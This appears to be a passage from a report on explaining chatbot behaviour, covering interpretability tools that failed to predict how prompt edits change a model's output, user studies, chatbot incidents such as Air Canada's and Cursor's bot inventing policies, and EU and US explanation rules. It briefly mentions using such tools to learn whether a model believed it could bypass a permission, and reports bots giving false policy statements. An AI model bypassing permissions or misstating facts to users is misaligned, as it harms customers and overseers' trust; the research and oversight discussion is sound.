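| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions worse. More tool calls made no difference, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 improve the instructions overnight. The tools also didn't help when the model under study was Qwen3-8B.

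The predictors did use the tools, which sometimes helped and sometimes misled them. In one case, Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The predictor had to estimate how likely it was that adding that the chatbot must reply in natural language would help. The NLA's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from those that don't, and the predictor correctly lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25. In another case, Gemma had to look up streamers' goals and chose the channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned and which Gemma had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect.

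The NLA shifted predictions toward "no effect". Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. This is probably because the descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the descriptions included the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

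Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether activations lack this information, as Bazzani and Mossing suspect, or current tools fail to detect it. The same kinds of tools have done well at finding secrets that researchers trained into a model. Those secrets show up as something foreign to the conversation, while the cause of an ordinary mistake can usually be read in the prompt.

The study also weakens an argument for using NLAs to generate hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues described four behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had explained with NLAs, left out the causes, and asked two older Claude models to guess them. For each behaviour, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. For replies in the wrong language, Opus 4.1's first guess was the published cause, faulty training data, in 9 of 10 attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions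 knew the answers, which may have made guessing easier, but the comparison suggests that the NLAs' hypotheses were less surprising than they seemed.

These results come from fairly simple behaviours whose causes an edit can isolate. Developers mostly use such tools where no edit can settle the question, for example to find out whether a model believed that it was allowed to bypass a permission. Finding that belief reassures people only if it implies that the model would have stopped without it, which is a causal claim. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive, which seems right. The tools may still work on hard cases, but their failure on easy ones leaves no support for relying on them there.

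The same prompt edits can also serve as training data. Models trained to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour became substantially better at it, even on kinds of prompt absent from training. But a different model trained on the same data predicted the behaviour equally well, so there was no sign that the models used information about themselves that was unavailable to other models.

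### Do people do better with the explanation?

Explanations are for people, so the most direct test is to give them to one group and not to another. In the husky study, fewer students trusted the deliberately bad classifier after they saw the highlighted snow. But the same students judged the classifier before and after seeing the highlights, and no group looked at the pictures twice without them, so some may have changed their minds just from thinking longer.

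When nobody knows whether the model is right, a change in trust is hard to interpret. Suppose a chatbot gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones. Without explanations, people accept 50 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 60 and 25. They trust the chatbot more with explanations, but they make the correct decision 65 times out of 100 either way. A study that measured only trust would make the explanations look successful. Asking people which explanation seems more accurate, as in MExGen's evaluation, has a similar weakness because it measures plausibility.

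Researchers can test an explanation by asking people to use it to predict the model's output. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, extended such tests from yes-or-no questions to news summaries and medical suggestions. The models' own explanations helped users predict the summaries for changed inputs, but were much less useful for predicting the medical suggestions.

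The difference makes sense. If a model's explanation is that it puts the place and date of an event first, a reader can apply that to any article. If the explanation is that it suggested rest because the patient has a mild fever, the reader still needs medical knowledge to guess what it would suggest for a rash. Limpijankit and colleagues therefore think the test suits tasks that depend on skill better than tasks that depend on knowledge. The tenant's question depends on knowledge. Even if an explanation that mentions normal wear is entirely faithful, a tenant who doesn't know what the term covers might wrongly guess how the model would answer a question about a burn mark.

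## What do users, operators and regulators need explained about deployed chatbots?

A tenant who asks a chatbot why it answered "No" may care more about whether the answer is right than about how the model arrived at it. The company that runs the chatbot asks why it gave that answer because it wants to stop wrong answers from recurring. If the tenant relies on a wrong answer and loses the deposit, a court has to decide who should pay.

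### Where people meet chatbots

In a 2023 report, *Chatbots in Consumer Finance*, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau estimated that about 37% of the US population had used a bank's chatbot in 2022. The ten largest US commercial banks all had one. The US tax agency reported in September 2023 that its chatbots and automated phone agents had served 13 million taxpayers. In a 2024 KFF poll, 17% of US adults said they used chatbots for health information at least once a month, though the poll covered general chatbots such as ChatGPT, not ones set up by hospitals.

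In a 2023 survey by the research firm Gartner, customers who used a customer service chatbot got a return or cancellation resolved 58% of the time, but a billing dispute only 17% of the time (cited in Brinsa, 2026, *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*).

These figures are several years old, so current use is probably higher. Many of the older chatbots also followed scripts. A company can explain a scripted answer by quoting the script, much as MYCIN's developers could quote a rule, but it has no script to quote when a language model wrote the answer.

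### Two policies that did not exist

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but it linked to a page that said the airline gave no such reductions after the trip. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction, and the airline refused.

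The case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its agents or representatives said, including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected it. The airline also pointed out that the linked page was correct, but the tribunal said customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another. In February 2024 it found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

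Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used, and the chatbot may not have been a language model. The tribunal could still decide the case because it had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and the text of the real policy.

The second case began in April 2025, when some users of Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, found that switching computers logged them out. One of them wrote to the company's support address. The reply, signed "Sam", said that a subscription covered only one device. Cursor had no such policy. Other users read about it online, and some cancelled their subscriptions.

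Michael Truell, one of the company's founders, then said publicly that an AI support bot had written the email. He apologised, refunded the user and promised to label AI-written support emails. He also said that a recent change to login security might have caused the logouts. That would explain the logouts but not why the bot invented a rule. No court or regulator ruled on the matter.

In a third case, which is still open, New York City sued the car-shopping site CarGurus in October 2026 over hidden fees, false advertising and what the city calls a misleading AI chatbot, according to Newsroom America's *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal* (2026).

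### A refused phone contract

European law on explanations developed around automated decisions, and the leading case concerns a credit assessment rather than a chatbot. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, known in court as CK, a contract for €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked how she had been assessed, Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

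The facts in the judgment, republished on the free legal database BAILII, suggest that this explanation was false. The score CK received showed very good credit, but the assessment behind the refusal had found that she could not afford €10 a month.

An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the firm had explained too little, but the firm added nothing, and the city authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK sued again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed what the firm should disclose at a minimum:

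- the personal data it had used
- the mathematical formula
- the value it gave CK on each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the explanation.

The Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the EU, which ruled on 27 February 2025. The Court found that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" when a solely automated decision significantly affects them. Wachter and colleagues had read the regulation in 2017 as containing no binding right of this kind. The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and easily understood form. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets this standard. The complexity of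 a company's system does not excuse it from giving the explanation.

The Court therefore requires an explanation to be both faithful and intelligible. A full printout of a model's written reasoning could fail because it is too long, and a clear justification that the model writes afterwards could fail because it does not describe the method actually applied.

The Court also suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. This closely resembles the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed for rejected loan applicants. It works well for a credit formula, which returns the same score every time. If a language model made the decision, the company would have to run each version of the application repeatedly and report rates, as a prompt-counterfactual explanation does. It might then tell an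 applicant that, with an income of £45,000, they would have been approved in eight runs out of ten.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret, but the Court did not accept this as a reason to withhold everything. The company must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally refused access whenever it would reveal a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR.

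This right applies only to decisions. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a score can count as a decision if the company that receives it relies on it heavily. If a letting agency has a language model score applicants and turns away those with low scores, the applicants can probably demand an explanation. The tenant who asks about a scuffed floor can't, because the chatbot gave them information without making a decision about them.

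### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a second right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person can invoke it when an organisation has based a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must be listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes uses in hiring and credit scoring. The right does not cover the critical infrastructure systems on that list, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

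*The right to obtain an explanation of the decision-making procedure* (2025) points out that Article 86, unlike the GDPR, also covers decisions that a person makes with the help of an AI system. If an employee reads a chatbot's assessment of a loan application and then refuses the loan, the applicant still has a right to an explanation.

The organisation must explain what part the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Much of this explanation concerns office procedure. A bank could say that the model sorted applications into three groups, that an employee read only the top two, and that the applicant's was in the third. The bank can say this without examining the model's internals, and it may be the most useful thing the applicant could learn. It is harder to explain why the model put the application in the third group. Article 86 gives companies no detailed instructions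 on how to comply, according to a manual for the Austrian Ministry of Social Affairs.

It is also unclear whether anyone can use the right in Article 86 yet. Most of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed some parts, but not Article 86. However, Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended dates, shows that the main sections on high-risk systems, including the rule that classifies a system as high-risk, do not apply to Annex III uses until 2 December 2027.

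A person who wants an explanation today could argue that lawmakers chose not to delay Article 86. The preamble to the amending law, on the EU's official site EUR-Lex, attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities, and a bank can tell an applicant what part a model played without either. The bank could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rule applies, so Article 86 does not yet cover any system. A court could decide either way, but the bank's reading seems stronger because a listed system is not always high-risk. The classification rule exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, and until it applies nobody can say which ones.

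### Duties that stop short of an explanation

Most rules that mention chatbots require something other than an explanation. According to the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), the AI Act's transparency duties now apply to any product that talks to users, whether or not it is high-risk. Under these duties, the company providing the product generally has to make clear that users are dealing with an AI system, but does not have to explain the system's answers.

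On 20 October 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule for automated customer service that covers both AI chatbots and ordinary phone menus. Samuel Levine, who heads the department, told reporters that companies "hid behind technology to ignore customer complaints" (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*).

Under the draft, as Brinsa describes it, a business would have to say at the start that the customer is dealing with a machine. Promising customer service and then repeatedly and unreasonably giving irrelevant or wrong answers would count as a deceptive practice. If the business offered no way to reach a person, the city would presume a violation unless the business proved otherwise. The customer should be able to join a queue for a person in a single step, such as pressing 0, and should get an estimate of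 the wait. If nobody is available or the queue is too long, the business could offer an alternative such as a callback.

Violators would have to compensate customers and pay fines of $525 for a first violation, rising to $3,500 for repeated ones. Under the draft, relying on a technology would also be no defence to a violation of any law the department enforces. Air Canada's argument about its chatbot would therefore fail in New York without a tribunal having to consider it. The public can comment on the proposal until 18 December 2026, so the final rule may differ.

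California has already passed a law that imposes a narrower duty. From 1 January 2027, businesses there must try to connect a customer with a person within 15 minutes or call back (PYMNTS, *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs*, 2026).

Canada's financial supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), sets out how companies should manage the risks of the models they use in its *Guideline E-23*. The new version takes effect on 1 May 2027. The earlier version covered only models that produce numerical estimates. According to the law firm DWW, the new one covers any model that "processes input data to generate results", which surely includes a bank's chatbot. It applies to models that a bank buys as well as those it builds, according to Torys' *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23 for AI governance* (2025). A bank that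 licenses a chatbot therefore remains responsible for it, even though the supplier may let the bank see only text.

Banks and insurers had asked for more guidance on explainability, and OSFI added some to its guideline for every stage of a model's life. How much a bank must do depends on its size and the risk. The guideline doesn't ban any type of model, so a bank may use one that nobody can fully explain if the bank manages the risk in other ways. The guideline governs the relationship between a bank and its supervisor, so a customer can't rely on it to learn why a chatbot gave a certain answer.

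| Duty | Source | Who benefits directly | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain an automated decision | GDPR | The person it affects | In force |
| Explain a decision that used a high-risk system | AI Act, Article 86 | The person it affects | Unclear until December 2027 |
| Disclose that the user is talking to a machine | AI Act | Every user | In force |
| Disclose the machine, offer a person and compile yearly figures | New York City's draft rule | Customers and the city | Open for comment |
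| Try to connect the customer with a person | California law | Customers | Applies from January 2027 |
| Manage a model's risks, including its explainability | Guideline E-23 | The supervisor | Applies from May 2027 |

### What a customer can learn

A reliable statement of the refund policy would have been enough for Moffatt, who did not need to know which words of the question had influenced the chatbot. For questions like this, a chatbot can help most by showing the passage its answer is actually based on. Air Canada's chatbot gave a link that looked like a source, but the linked page contradicted the answer.

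When a chatbot answers from documents, ContextCite can check how much the answer depended on each sentence in them. If no sentence mattered much, or if the most influential one contradicts the answer, the company could hold the answer back or warn the customer. The check requires extra runs of the model, which are practical for a refund question but perhaps not for every message. The model's supplier also may not provide the probabilities that ContextCite needs.

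Letting the chatbot explain itself is cheaper, but its explanation may be false in ways a customer cannot detect. If Cursor's user had asked "Sam" to explain the one-device rule, the bot would probably have given a reason.

Some customers would rather have a way to get past an automated system than an explanation of it. Brinsa quotes an anonymous comment on New York's proposal from someone who had spent over four minutes yelling at a pharmacy's automated phone system to leave a message. The commenter did not ask for a person and would have accepted a voicemail inbox.

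### What an operator can trace

To find out why the bot invented a rule, Cursor's engineers would need the complete prompt, including the hidden instructions and any documents the software retrieved, along with the model's version and sampling settings. If the supplier has since replaced the model, running the prompt again would only show how the new model behaves.

With a full record, they can run the prompt 100 times. If the invented rule appears in 90 of the answers, something in the prompt or the model reliably causes it. They can then remove or rewrite one part of the prompt at a time and see whether the rate falls. Perhaps a help page about security mentions "one device" in another context, and rewriting that page would solve the problem.

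If the bot invents the rule only twice in 100 runs, the email was mostly bad luck. Rewriting a help page will do little, and it makes more sense to have the software check every statement about policy against a list of real policies. Even if the true rate is 2%, there is a $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%, chance that the engineers will see no invented rule in 100 runs, so a clean result would not show that the fault had gone away.

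Tools that read activations could suggest where to look, as they did when Anthropic found the faulty training data behind Claude's replies in the wrong language. But most operators rent a model over the internet and have no access to its activations. Their main option is to change the prompt and count the results, which is also the method with the best record in tests.

### What an auditor can count

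An auditor wants to know how a chatbot treats thousands of customers, and an explanation of one answer says little about that. It is more useful to draw a random sample of conversations and check the answers against the company's real policies. If the chatbot gives wrong answers at a rate $p$, the probability of finding none in a sample of $n$ is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives approximately

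$$n\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

An auditor who checks 300 conversations and finds no mistakes can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of all conversations contain one. At a bank with a million conversations a year, that could still mean up to 10,000 conversations with mistakes.

To look for discrimination, the auditor can send the same question many times, changing only the customer's name. If the chatbot advises 60% of customers with one kind of name to dispute a charge and 54% of the others, a thousand runs of each version are enough to show that the difference is unlikely to be chance. The auditor has to count the answers first, and an explanation might then help find the cause.

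The auditor also has to choose the right measure. Companies often judge a support bot by its *containment*, the share of conversations that never reach an employee. Brinsa points out that a customer who gives up counts the same as one who gets help. If 800 of 1,000 customers never reach an employee, containment is 80%, even if 300 of those 800 gave up.

New York's draft would require businesses to count, at least once a year, how many automated conversations ended in a resolution without a transfer and how many involved a customer who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. The second count would include people who come back because the first attempt failed, but not those who never return. The logs would record whether the customer reached a person, joined a queue or got an alternative. According to the article's summary on Brinsa's site Chatbots Behaving Badly, the logs would not show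 whether that person then fixed the problem.

### What a court has to establish

In Moffatt's case, the tribunal had to find out what the chatbot said, whether it was wrong, whether Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and how much that had cost. It settled all of this from the conversation, the policy and the receipts. A list of the words that most influenced the chatbot's answer would have added nothing, but records of testing might have helped, because Air Canada could have used them to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

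A technical explanation matters more when the dispute is about the reason for a decision. If a rejected tenant claims that their nationality counted against them in a letting agency's model, the court needs to know whether the result would have been different with another nationality. An expert can test that by changing the nationality on the application and running it through the model many times. The court will have to decide whether the claim also requires changing details that usually go with nationality, such as the language of the references.

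Companies may also argue about who caused a mistake. Suppose an airline pays a passenger because of its chatbot's wrong answer, then tries to recover the money from the model's supplier. The airline has a weak case if removing one outdated page from its documents makes the error disappear. If the error persists without any of the airline's documents, the model is the more likely cause. Both sides would need the same records to run this test.

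### Do technical explanations help in law?

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that a right to an explanation is probably the wrong remedy. Most people lack the time and knowledge to use an explanation, so the right can make them feel more in control than they are. Edwards and Veale put more hope in duties that don't depend on individuals complaining, such as assessing a system's risks before anyone uses it and certifying it independently. The 2025 article *The Right to Explanation* describes the right's effectiveness as contested, partly because it is hard to explain what a complex model does in a way people can understand.

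Sebastian Bordt, Michèle Finck and colleagues add a technical objection in a 2022 paper on explanations in adversarial situations. When a company refuses someone a loan, the two have opposing interests, and the company produces the explanation. Methods such as LIME and SHAP leave many choices open, so the company can pick settings that produce a harmless-looking explanation without saying anything it knows to be false. Nguyen's experiments make this worry more serious for language models, since even seemingly trivial settings changed which tokens scored highest.

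The Court of Justice gives the main argument on the other side, which is that a person who doesn't know the reasons for a decision can't effectively contest it. Testing might show that a lender's model is accurate for 98% of applicants, but this doesn't help CK if she is among the other 2%. She needs to know which of her data counted against her, because some of it may be wrong. Records alone don't solve this either, since she would have to find the relevant line among thousands.

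Much of the disagreement comes from treating answers and decisions as one problem. When a chatbot only gives information, Edwards and Veale's approach seems right. Moffatt won without any explanation, and New York's proposed rule would make it easier for others to do the same. When a model makes a decision about someone, the Court's argument is stronger, but Bordt and colleagues are right that the company should not be the only one able to check the explanation.

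Counterfactual explanations answer part of their objection because another person can test them. If a lender tells CK that she would have got the contract with a different address, an expert can change the address and rerun the assessment. The lender could still choose to mention the address and omit her age, so the expert should be free to try other changes too. The Vienna court's expert wanted CK to be able to check the explanation herself, using a year of other people's scores. When such material contains trade secrets or other people's data, the Court of Justice instead sends it to a judge or the data protection authority, who decides how much of it she may see.
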